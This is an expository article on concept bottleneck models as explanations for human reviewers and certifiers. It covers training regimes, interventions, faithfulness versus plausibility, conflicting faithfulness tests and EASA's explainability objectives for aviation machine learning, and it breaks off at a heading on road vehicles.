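# Concept bottleneck layers as explanations for human reviewers and certifiers

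## What a concept bottleneck is

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that reaches its output in two steps. It first uses the input, usually an image, to predict a list of properties that people chose and named beforehand, called concepts. It then predicts the answer from those concepts alone, which is why the layer that holds them is called a bottleneck. This layer has one number for each concept, and training pushes each number towards the concept it stands for. Ordinary image classifiers also have intermediate layers, often with thousands of numbers, but nobody has given those numbers a meaning.

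The idea is older than its name. Around 2009 researchers built systems of this kind to recognise faces and animals, and networks that went straight from pixels to answer soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea with modern networks, and their leading example was a knee X-ray. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee by severity, partly by looking for bone spurs and for a narrowed space between the bones. Call the image x. The first part of the network, the concept encoder g, turns x into ten numbers, among them one for spurs on the inner side of the thigh bone and one for narrowing on the inner side of the joint. The second part, the label predictor f, turns those ten numbers into a grade y. The whole model is then

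y = f(g(x)).

If g gives high values for spurs and narrowing, f returns a high grade. A radiologist can read the ten values from the middle of the network and compare them with the picture.

*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) states the hope behind the design, which is that the concepts should explain the prediction well because all information passes through the bottleneck on its way from input to output. The architecture ensures only that the information passes through the bottleneck, so people still have to check whether the concepts explain the prediction.

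### Annotations and scores

To train a CBM, developers usually need the right answer for every training image and a concept annotation, which records the concepts the image shows. Once the model is in use, it needs only the image.

The annotations come from people and are less reliable than the phrase "true concept values" suggests. In the knee data, a single radiologist read most of the concepts. The Osteoarthritis Initiative, which collected the X-rays, had its readers assess most concepts only in participants who had reached a threshold grade of arthritis in at least one knee. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed an earlier analysis and set those concepts to zero, so some of the concept values are assumptions based on the arthritis grade.

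The encoder's raw output for a yes-or-no concept is a logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), converts it to a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 2 becomes about 0.88 and a logit of 4 becomes about 0.98. Logits and probabilities are both soft concept scores. Rounding the probability to present or absent gives a hard concept score, so the label predictor receives the same input for 0.51 and 0.98. *CB-SLICE* (2026), a method for finding groups of images on which a classifier fails, rounds at 0.5. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez use a variant in which the hard model averages the label predictor's output over the possible combinations of present and absent concepts, weighting each combination by its probability.

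Soft scores tend to give better predictions. Havasi and colleagues attribute this partly to information leakage, where the scores carry information about the label that the true concept values don't. *CB-SLICE* uses hard scores for this reason.

### Three ways to train one

Koh and colleagues compared three training regimes, which differ in what the label predictor learns from. Later work has mostly kept the names they gave these regimes. Here, c stands for the annotated concepts, L_C for the error on the concepts and L_Y for the error on the label.

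In independent training, the label predictor learns only from the human annotations, by minimising L_Y(f(c), y), while the encoder separately minimises L_C(g(x), c). The label predictor's inputs therefore differ between training and use, because it is trained on clean annotations but then receives the encoder's uncertain and sometimes wrong scores.

Sequential training removes the mismatch. Developers train the encoder first, freeze it, and then train the label predictor on the encoder's predicted scores by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y). The label predictor can then adjust for the encoder's errors, for example by giving less weight to a concept that the encoder often gets wrong.

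Joint training also feeds the label predictor with predicted scores, but the encoder is still changing while it does so. Both parts minimise one sum:

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_C(g(x), c).

λ sets the weight of a concept error relative to a label error. As λ approaches zero, concept errors stop affecting training and the result is an ordinary network. As λ grows very large, the result approaches sequential training. In between, the encoder can shift its version of a concept if that helps predict the label. Koh and colleagues set λ to 1 for a knee task and 0.01 for a bird task, so an error on any single bird concept counted a hundredth as much as an error on the species.

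*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) summarizes how most of the field sees the trade-off between accuracy and keeping concepts true to their intended human meaning. Joint training often gives the best accuracy, but the concepts may drift from that meaning. Independent training stays closest to it but tends to predict less accurately, and sequential training is a compromise between the two. A reader who knows only that a product "uses a concept bottleneck" does not know which of these trade-offs its developers made.

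### Interventions

The two-part design also lets a person intervene, which means replacing a predicted concept value by hand and recomputing the decision. Suppose the encoder has scored a bone spur that the radiologist can see is an artefact of the image. She overwrites that one value, and the label predictor recomputes the grade. She can also use an intervention to check whether the grade would still be severe if the joint space were normal.

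How she overwrites the value depends on what the label predictor takes as input. In the knee model the concepts are graded quantities, and Koh and colleagues copied in the true value. If the label predictor takes probabilities, she can write in a 0 or a 1. If it takes logits, there is no exact equivalent, because a probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues instead took the logits that the encoder had produced for that concept over the training data, and wrote in their 95th percentile if the concept was truly present and their 5th if it was absent. So if 95% of the training logits for "red wing" were below 3, she would write in a 3 to mark the wing as red.

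Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that this is an ad hoc workaround, since images that show a concept have a range of logits and the rule uses only one. Koh and colleagues tried the obvious alternative on bird images, feeding the label predictor probabilities from the start. Interventions worked better, but the error without intervention rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

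An intervention changes a number inside the model without changing the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting a "swelling" score could still make the predicted grade more accurate, even though causing swelling in a real knee would not cause arthritis. The radiologist therefore learns from her question how the model responds, which is what she needs to learn if she wants to understand the model.

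### The 2020 study and the bird dataset

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. The knee task had 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, where an observation is one knee at one visit. Of the eighteen recorded clinical features, they kept ten as the concepts and dropped the other eight because almost no X-ray showed them. They also merged the two lowest grades to make a scale from 0 to 3.

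The bird task used CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), and much of the later evidence on CBMs also comes from this dataset. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) count it among the most widely used datasets in the CBM literature. CUB holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and each photograph has labels for 312 binary attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour (Wah, Branson and colleagues, *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*). The attributes come from an online tool for identifying birds, and workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, supplied the labels. Wah and colleagues warn that such labels are more prone to error and personal judgement than the species names are.

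Koh and colleagues dealt with the noise by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species share. The cleaned labels can describe features that a photograph doesn't show, such as the belly colour of a bird whose belly is turned away. A label predictor trained on these annotations sees at most 200 different rows of concepts, one per species. Caltech also warns that some CUB images appear in ImageNet, a large image collection commonly used to pretrain networks, including the one Koh and colleagues started from. Any resulting boost in accuracy probably helps ordinary networks and CBMs alike, so the overlap casts more doubt on the absolute accuracies than on the comparison.

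The table gives their results on images held out from training. RMSE, the root mean square error, measures the typical size of an error. It is in grade points for the grade and in standard deviations for the knee concepts, because Koh and colleagues had rescaled the concepts. An ordinary network has no concept layer, so for the last row they trained a linear probe, a simple model that predicts each concept from the network's internal activations.

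| Model | Knee grade (RMSE) | Bird species (error) | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Bird concepts (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3% (probe) |

On knees the bottleneck cost nothing, and the sequential CBM needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. This is less surprising than it sounds, because radiologists use these same concepts when they assign the grade. Koh and colleagues also worked out a simplified case, an independent CBM made of two linear regressions, with k concepts and d input numbers. With unlimited data, the ratio of its avoidable error to that of a direct regression is at most

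((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where σ_Y² and σ_C² are the noise in the label and in the concepts. With one concept per hundred input numbers, and concepts a tenth as noisy as the label, the bound comes to a tenth. A few clean concepts, in other words, can be a real help.

The bird task was harder. Koh and colleagues describe their CBMs as competitive with ordinary networks, which is fair for the joint model, at 19.9% error against 17.5% for the ordinary network. The independent and sequential models were more than six points behind. The joint model is also the only one of the three whose training allows the label to reshape the concepts. The concept error was about 3%, but a model that always answered "absent" would be wrong only about 10% of the time, because a typical bird concept is present in roughly one case in ten.

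Koh and colleagues also trained the models on images in which each bird species had its own kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The joint CBM misclassified 48.2% of the birds, which is still high but lower than the ordinary network's 62.7%. They did not expect every set of concepts to protect against such a change.

The accuracy gap has since narrowed. Using only some of the CUB attributes, Almudévar and colleagues report 77.6% accuracy for a CBM and 77.4% for an ordinary network, with 96.3% of concept predictions correct. They see this mainly as a symptom of leakage.

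### Who reads the concepts

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* that anyone asking whether a system is interpretable should also ask to whom. They distinguish six roles, from the people who build a system to the people whose data went into it. Two kinds of reader matter most for concept bottlenecks.

A reviewer judges individual decisions made by a model in use. The radiologist is a reviewer, and so were the participants whom Bogani and colleagues asked to classify emails or photographs of sparrows one at a time. Some of them saw six concepts on the screen, shown as blue or grey boxes. In Tomsett and colleagues' scheme, reviewers are operators, who use the system directly, or executors, who make decisions based on its output.

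A certifier judges, before or during deployment, whether a system is acceptable for a defined use. Tomsett and colleagues use the term "examiners" for people who test, audit or investigate a system, and who need information about its inner workings and training data as well as explanations of its outputs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is a certifier, and its guidance on machine learning covers explainability. AINonline (2024) reports that the guidance is meant for companies applying for certification and extends to systems that make decisions automatically under human oversight. For such a system, EASA would be the certifier and the person overseeing the system would be the reviewer.

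The reviewer and the certifier use the same ten numbers differently. The reviewer has one X-ray. She can't infer from an average concept error whether this particular spur is real, but she can look at the image and judge for herself. The certifier has test results, and perhaps the label predictor's weights, and must judge the model on knees that nobody has X-rayed yet. Both would like to treat the concepts as the model's reasons. Does naming the middle layer show either of them why the model decides as it does?

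## Faithful and plausible explanations

A list of concept scores can look like a good reason for a decision even if the model did not base the decision on them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the reasoning process behind the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other, because plausibility depends on the people who read it and faithfulness depends on the model.

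Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, give an example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation. Someone asks a language model whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is believable, with "no" as option A and "yes" as option B. The model picks B and explains that throw-ins are common in football. The person then swaps the options. The model picks B again, which now means "no", and explains that goalkeepers and defenders usually take throws. Either explanation could convince a reader who saw only that one. But only the order of the options had changed, and the order appears in neither explanation.

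An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri et al., 2022) cites the example of a classifier that learned to recognise huskies by the snow around them. "There is snow in the picture" would be a faithful explanation of its decisions, but a terrible reason for calling a dog a husky. An engineer who read it would immediately know that something was wrong with the classifier.

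Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. If a concept encoder gives a high score to a bone spur that isn't there, and this raises the grade, a faithful explanation includes the spur.

### The trouble with convincing explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a decision has legal consequences. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reasoned. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge will rely on grounds that the model never used, whereas an odd-looking explanation would at least make the judge cautious.

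They therefore argue that people's opinions of an explanation are no evidence of its faithfulness. Anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Better decisions by users are no evidence either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random nouns and verbs when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the others and do better at their task, although the highlighted words had no part in the model's reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats utility (whether an explanation helps people reach their goal) as a third property that needs its own evaluation.

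In a second 2020 paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue against pursuing plausibility as a goal in itself, even alongside faithfulness. People sometimes explain things to persuade, but a person who asks why a model made a decision wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right, even if it was. An explanation designed to persuade will also persuade when the model is wrong, which Jacovi and Goldberg liken to a lie rather than an innocent mistake. They would rather show the user the model's steps and let her decide whether they are plausible.

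Concept bottlenecks are especially prone to this problem because people choose the concepts, and they pick ones that make sense to them. "Bone spur" and "narrowed joint space" look like good reasons for a diagnosis of arthritis regardless of how the network processed the image. Their plausibility comes from the vocabulary, so a radiologist can learn very little about the model from it.

### Interpretable models and fitted explanations

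The main argument for building the explanation into the model comes from Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She objects to explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler model that developers fit after training to imitate the first. She argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, it could replace the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the person relying on it doesn't know whether it is wrong in the case at hand.

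Even close agreement would not make the explanation faithful. Rudin gives the example of models that predict rearrest after prison. Most of them use age and criminal history and don't use race explicitly, but in the data she knows, both correlate with race. A second model that did use race could therefore imitate one of these models fairly well. The explanation "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" would then fit the predictions but misdescribe how the model made them. Rudin suggests that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

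Rudin's alternative is a model simple enough to be its own explanation. She reports that three rules about age and the number of past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. She denies that interpretability generally reduces accuracy, at least where the data consist of meaningful variables. Images are harder because single pixels mean nothing, but she thinks some forms of interpretability are possible there without losing accuracy. A CBM is one attempt at this, with the concepts as the meaningful variables.

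A bottleneck also makes the explanation part of the computation, because the label predictor works only from the concept scores. Reviewers therefore don't have to ask how well the scores imitate the model, as they would with a fitted explanation, which developers could delete without changing any decision.

This is an advantage, but it falls short of what Rudin's three rules offer. Those rules use a defendant's age and past crimes, which a person can check in records without the model. The ten knee scores come from a deep network as opaque as any other, so a CBM is at best interpretable from the concepts onward.

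Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting Rudin's argument uncritically. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that should be tested in the same way as an explanation fitted afterwards. They cite attention, a mechanism in language models that gives each word of the input a weight. Some researchers had treated these weights as an inherent explanation because the model computes with them, but later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

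Their second paper examines a design even closer to the CBM. One part of the model, the selector, highlights some words of a text, and another part, the predictor, classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers call the highlighted words faithful because they are provably the predictor's only input. But the selector could determine the answer first and encode it in the positions of the words it highlights, for example by choosing words near the start for a good review and near the end for a bad one. Jacovi and Goldberg tested for this by training a separate classifier on the positions without the words. On film reviews, it matched one model's decisions 69% of the time and another's 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. The results show that the design didn't guarantee that the predictors ignored the positions, though Jacovi and Goldberg note that they don't prove the predictors used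 them.

### Three claims in one phrase

Jacovi and Goldberg credit Jain and colleagues with the phrase "faithful by construction" for explanations of this kind. Applied to a CBM, the phrase combines three claims:

1. The decision depends only on the concept scores.
2. Each score stands for the concept it is named after, and for nothing else.
3. A person can follow the path from the scores to the decision.

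A model of the form f(g(x)) automatically satisfies the first claim, but not necessarily the others. Rizzo and colleagues distinguish between the evidence people take from a model and the interpretation they put on it. For example, a spur score of 0.9 is evidence and is certainly part of the model's computation, but "the model found a bone spur" is an interpretation of that score and can be false.

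Suppose a CBM grades two knees with identical bone spurs. One X-ray comes from a hospital that treats mostly severe cases, and during joint training the encoder has learned to raise the spur score for that hospital's images. That knee gets a spur score of 0.9, and the other gets 0.7. The label predictor multiplies each score by 3 and rounds, so the knees get grades 3 and 2. Each grade depends only on the score, and the calculation is easy to follow. But the grades differ because of the hospital, even though the score is named "spur".

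If developers corrected the encoder and also gave the label predictor a second input directly from the image, the scores would represent their concepts, but the decision would no longer depend on the scores alone. If they removed that input and used a deep network as the label predictor, the decision would depend only on accurate scores, but nobody could follow how the network used them.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a real case using pictures of coloured and patterned shapes. They studied models in which developers add the concept layer to an already trained network. Despite the term "post-hoc", the layer is still part of the computation that produces the label. One of these models classified almost every picture correctly. When they replaced its label predictor with the ideal rule for getting from the true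 concepts to the class, accuracy fell to 4%, compared with 3% for guessing. The scores contained enough information to identify the class, but they didn't represent the concepts they were named after.

Each claim needs a different kind of test. To check that the decision depends only on the scores, an auditor can search the architecture for a side channel, or hold the scores fixed, change the image and see whether the output changes. Some developers add a side channel deliberately. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) describes designs where an extra connection captures information that the concepts miss, but part of the prediction then bypasses the concepts.

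Checking what the scores represent requires images with known concepts. Concept accuracy shows how well one can recover the concept from the score, but not whether the score also contains other information. Almudévar and colleagues address this in training by also requiring the model to predict the score from the concept. Moreau and colleagues measure leakage as how much more the scores reveal about the label than the true concepts do. Accuracy on the final task doesn't show whether the scores represent the concepts, since Schmalwasser and colleagues got competitive accuracy from concept layers with random weights, whose scores were meaningless.

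Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-supplied answers to test faithfulness, because those answers reflect how people think the model should reason. Concept annotations are a legitimate way to test whether a score measures the concept it is named after, because that concept is a human one. But they can't show which concepts a decision depended on. To find that out, an auditor has to change the scores and see whether the decision changes, or read the label predictor itself. Researchers can separately test whether people understand the explanation by giving them the input and the explanation and asking them to predict the model's output.

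### Degrees of faithfulness, and tests that disagree

Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information, and for some inputs it will differ from the model's reasoning. They consider it unproductive to declare a whole method unfaithful because of one such input, as researchers had often done, since nearly every method would fail that test. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs, and then asking whether that is enough for the intended use.

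Results vary by task. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied a faithfulness test to SHAP, a widely used method that gives each input feature a share of the credit for a prediction. SHAP's violation rate was 6% on Californian house prices and 26% on wine quality. The argument for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree suits some claims about concept bottlenecks better than others. A score can be a better or worse measure of bone spurs, and a label predictor can be easier or harder to follow. An architecture either has a side channel or doesn't, although the side channel's influence can vary.

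Faithfulness is a matter of degree, and researchers have several measures of it that conflict. On the same house prices, a different test applied to only 10% of cases, and SHAP failed it in 76% of those. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared two faithfulness metrics for explanations in ordinary language, using four language models and a set of common-sense questions. The metrics disagreed on 48% of the questions on average, about as often as two coin tosses would.

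Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, think that much of this disagreement arises because an explanation doesn't settle what exactly it asserts. Suppose that a model calls a knee severe and the explanation is "bone spurs". This could mean that the model's score would fall without the spurs, or that the spurs alone would be enough to keep it high. There is a standard test for each reading. Write s(x) for the model's score on the full input and R for the features in the explanation. Then

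comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R),

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone).

A faithful explanation should have a high comprehensiveness value, because removing the real reasons should lower the score, and a low sufficiency value, because keeping only those reasons should preserve it.

Both tests work on a label predictor if concepts replace input features. For example, an invented predictor with three concepts gives a 0.9 probability of severe arthritis if the joint space is narrow and the bone has hardened. Otherwise it gives 0.6 if there are spurs and 0.1 if there are none. A knee with all three concepts gets 0.9. Which single concept explains that prediction more faithfully, spurs or narrowing?

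| Explanation | Score with this concept alone | Score without this concept | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurs | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Narrowing | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Spurs score higher on sufficiency, and narrowing scores higher on comprehensiveness. Both tests are working correctly, and their results would conflict even if every concept score were perfect and the model had no side channel. The conflict disappears if the radiologist sees the whole rule, which fits in two sentences. A bottleneck makes this possible when the label predictor is small. With 112 concepts, somebody has to decide which few to show, and must again choose which test to use.

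Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight such tests in a common form and found that they differ in which input changes they examine, what counts as a good result and how they combine the results. A more precise measurement would therefore not settle the disagreement. The choice of test has to depend on the explanation's purpose, which Shanklin and colleagues illustrate with one detailed case. US lenders who refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in score among the applicant's factors and reports the factors with the largest shares.

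Shanklin and colleagues argue that because the notice should tell the applicant where she fell short of approval, the method should compare her with someone who only just qualified. It is harder to decide how to divide responsibility among factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The procedure splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the full 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

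Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also miss factors that matter. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither gets any blame. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of ranking method open. A radiologist who has time to double-check only two of ten concept scores faces the same difficulty as the applicant. She needs to find the errors whose correction would change the grade, and these may not be in the concepts with the largest shares of the credit.

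## What certifiers ask of an explanation

Certifiers' way of understanding aircraft software long predates neural networks and comes mostly from DO-178C, the standard that developers normally follow to get approval. For all but the least critical software, a certifier should be able to trace any requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace any piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it. Engineers call this bidirectional traceability.

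Suppose a warning must sound when an aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Developers break this into requirements detailed enough to program from, such as reading the altitude and comparing it with 500, and write a few lines of code for each. Testers then write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests run. If some code never runs, the developers have missed a requirement or a test, or the program contains something it doesn't need. For the most critical software, they must also show that every condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests do this for the landing gear warning: low with the gear up, which should sound it, and high with the gear up and low with the gear down, which should not.

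The certifier learns why each part of the program is there. She reads the program itself, so nobody has to ask whether an explanation of it is faithful.

### Why learned weights break the trace

A neural network that spots other aircraft in camera images can have a clear requirement, such as detecting an aircraft of a certain size at a certain distance. It also has code and may have millions of weights, but no one can say which requirement a particular weight serves. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes this problem to a missing level of design. The network's "source code" is in effect its training process and weights, and the requirements document specifies neither.

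Measuring how much code the tests run doesn't help much. A network's code mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a test on one image can run nearly all of it without showing how the network will handle another image.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also argues that DO-178C assumes deterministic software and that a trained network breaks this assumption. That part is less convincing, because a network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input. The difficulty is that nobody can work out from the requirements what that output will be. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) describe the problem better in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, as a shift from development driven by requirements to development driven by data. They consider the existing standards insufficient for that reason.

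A concept bottleneck restores part of the trace. A developer could require that a classifier call something a yield sign only if the scores for "red border" and "triangular shape" are high, and could trace this rule to the label predictor. She could also write a separate requirement for the red-border score and collect images to test it. The trace stops at the encoder, which still consists of learned weights.

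### The W-shaped process

EASA responds to the broken trace by examining how developers produce the weights. It developed this approach in two projects between 2019 and 2021 with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight control software. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting W-shaped process.

The conventional process is V-shaped. Developers work down from the requirements of the whole system to the code, then back up through tests of larger and larger parts until they reach the original requirements. The W-shaped process for machine learning has two low points, one where developers train the model and another where they install it on the aircraft's computer.

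Developers first turn the requirements for the learned component into requirements for its data, then collect and label the data. They choose the candidate architectures and decide how to measure success. After training, they evaluate the finished model on a test set not used in training. The evaluation should show how well the model is likely to do on new data and where it fails. The failures go into the safety assessment of the aircraft.

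The process has a second descent because the aircraft's computer usually differs from the one used for training, and converting the model can change its behaviour. Developers therefore check the converted model again, including its speed, memory use and accuracy. A further independent check covers whether they used the data correctly throughout and whether the data match the requirements. Developers verify the whole system's requirements only after these checks.

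For a concept bottleneck, the data would include the concept annotations. A certifier following this process could therefore ask about the knee X-rays where Koh and colleagues set the concepts to zero because no radiologist had assessed them, and about the belly colours recorded for birds whose bellies the photographs don't show. If the annotations are wrong, the encoder can pass all its tests and still score the wrong thing.

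EASA calls the evidence from this work "learning assurance". It should show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements, generalises and is robust. Most of this evidence concerns data and performance. Cima and colleagues therefore asked which gaps in learning assurance explanations could fill, and noted that groups use "explainability" in different and sometimes conflicting senses.

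In its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024), EASA concedes that the W-shaped process may not make a model's inner workings transparent enough, particularly for a neural network. It also insists that learning assurance comes first, because it considers explainability "impractical" without confidence that the system performs as intended. EASA therefore treats explanations as an addition to the performance evidence, so a developer can't offer a readable concept layer in place of a test.

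### Which EASA text applies

Issue 02 is guidance that EASA describes as not definitive. EASA can still refer to it in individual certification projects, and companies can learn from it what to expect. Two later texts extend this work.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal rulemaking proposal that it says contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that the proposal sets up a general framework and that a second proposal will connect that framework to the existing aviation rules. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as the year for the second proposal.

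The other text is a new issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released in June for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and systems whose human user is remote or absent. EASA (2026) still called it "Proposed Issue 03" in a paper for a September conference, so the objectives below come from Issue 02, the latest finished version.

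### What EASA wants for certifiers

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people information "on how an AI/ML application produces its results". The information has to be understandable, reliable and relevant, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. This definition covers both properties that Jacovi and Goldberg separate, plausibility and faithfulness. A plausible explanation that misdescribes the model might be understandable, but it wouldn't be reliable.

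EASA then divides the audience into two groups. Developers, certification authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators want a detailed view of the system's internals. End users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, need explanations that fit the task they are doing. EASA notes that details that help a developer might mean nothing to a pilot.

The first group's objectives are EXP-01 to EXP-09. The applicant, meaning the company that seeks approval, should:

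- identify the people other than end users who need explanations, with their roles and expertise (EXP-01);
- establish what each of them needs (EXP-02);
- choose and document methods that meet those needs, for the model as a whole, for single outputs or for both (EXP-03);
- have the system indicate how confident it is in its output (EXP-04);
- monitor whether inputs, outputs and confidence stay within their specified limits, and record the results (EXP-05 to EXP-08);
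- record enough data in operation to explain the system's behaviour afterwards (EXP-09).

Only the first three deal with explanations in the sense of the previous section. The others deal with confidence, monitoring and recording, which a developer can provide even for a completely opaque model.

EXP-02 matters most for a concept bottleneck because it is where EASA lists what explanations must at least help to do: strengthen the link between input and output, detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. In the earlier example of two knees, the encoder raised the spur score for X-rays from one hospital, which is bias and surely unintended behaviour too. A certifier who saw only the score and its name would miss this, so the concept layer would appear to satisfy EXP-02 while hiding a problem that the explanations are meant to help find.

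EASA's examples of methods for EXP-03 in image networks include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output, and local approximations, which fit a simpler model around a single decision. Rudin objects to fitted explanations of the second kind. Concept bottlenecks aren't among the examples, but EASA calls the list illustrative and expects it to change with research. Werner and colleagues confirm that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or processes for meeting them. A developer may therefore use either a concept bottleneck or an ordinary network with saliency maps.

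EASA restricts how critical a learned component may be. Aircraft designers assign each item a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. Initially, EASA will not accept level A or B components trained on labelled data. EASA says this is because experience with its guidance is limited and there are no accepted ways yet of meeting some of the harder objectives for the highest levels. It makes no exception for models that are easier to interpret.

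### What EASA wants for pilots and controllers

How much explanation the end user should get depends on what the system does. EASA classes a cockpit display that helps a pilot see nearby aircraft as Level 1A. At that level, the existing rules for cockpit design are enough and no special explanation is needed. A system that recommends an airport for a diversion is Level 1B, because the pilot has to judge the recommendation before acting on it. Level 2 systems can also make decisions and carry them out under a person's oversight. The objectives for developers and certifiers, however, apply at every level.

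From Level 1B up, EASA wants applicants to identify which outputs need an explanation (EXP-10) and to present explanations clearly and unambiguously (EXP-11). The level of detail should suit the task and the user's expertise (EXP-13), and the user should be able to adjust it if the system allows (EXP-14). Applicants should also decide when the explanation appears (EXP-15) and let the user ask for more (EXP-16). The last two objectives cover training on what the monitors may report (EXP-18) and warnings about unsafe conditions (EXP-19).

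EXP-12 requires explanations to be relevant, which EASA defines as letting the person judge whether the decision is appropriate. EASA says an explanation might include the steps of the reasoning and the weight given to each factor. This suits a concept bottleneck better than anything else in the guidance. If the label predictor is a weighted sum, a display could show each concept score next to its weight, and these would be the actual numbers used to compute the decision. But EASA also wants short explanations when time is short, and a pilot on final approach would not have time to read 112 concepts.

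Relevance in this sense is close to what Sun calls utility, and a useful explanation needn't be faithful. The objective closest to faithfulness is EXP-17, under which the applicant should ensure that the explanation is valid for each output that matters to the task. EASA explains how applicants might meet its objectives on clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but EXP-17 is a single sentence with no means of compliance. Applicants therefore have to propose their own test of validity and persuade EASA to accept it. Shanklin and colleagues found that the available tests can disagree even when each works correctly.

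Some of the guidance also encourages explanations that nobody has checked against the model. EASA expects pilots to learn in training how a system works and then interpret its decisions themselves in flight, which it calls "latent explainability". A pilot may find her own explanation convincing even when it is wrong.

EASA names building trust as one purpose of explanations for end users, and suggests that a system might reinforce trust by explaining its actions afterward. This is uncomfortably close to the persuasion that Jacovi and Goldberg warn about. EASA also acknowledges that an explanation reporting a malfunction will not raise the user's trust, though such an explanation is probably the most valuable one the user could get.

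In its September paper, EASA describes explainability more broadly. People should learn what a system is for, what it assumes, what its limits are and what its outputs mean, in as much detail as the operation and its risks require. The description doesn't mention how the system reaches its outputs, so a good manual could satisfy it. However, it comes from a summary for other authorities, which makes it weak evidence of a change in policy.

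### Road vehicles

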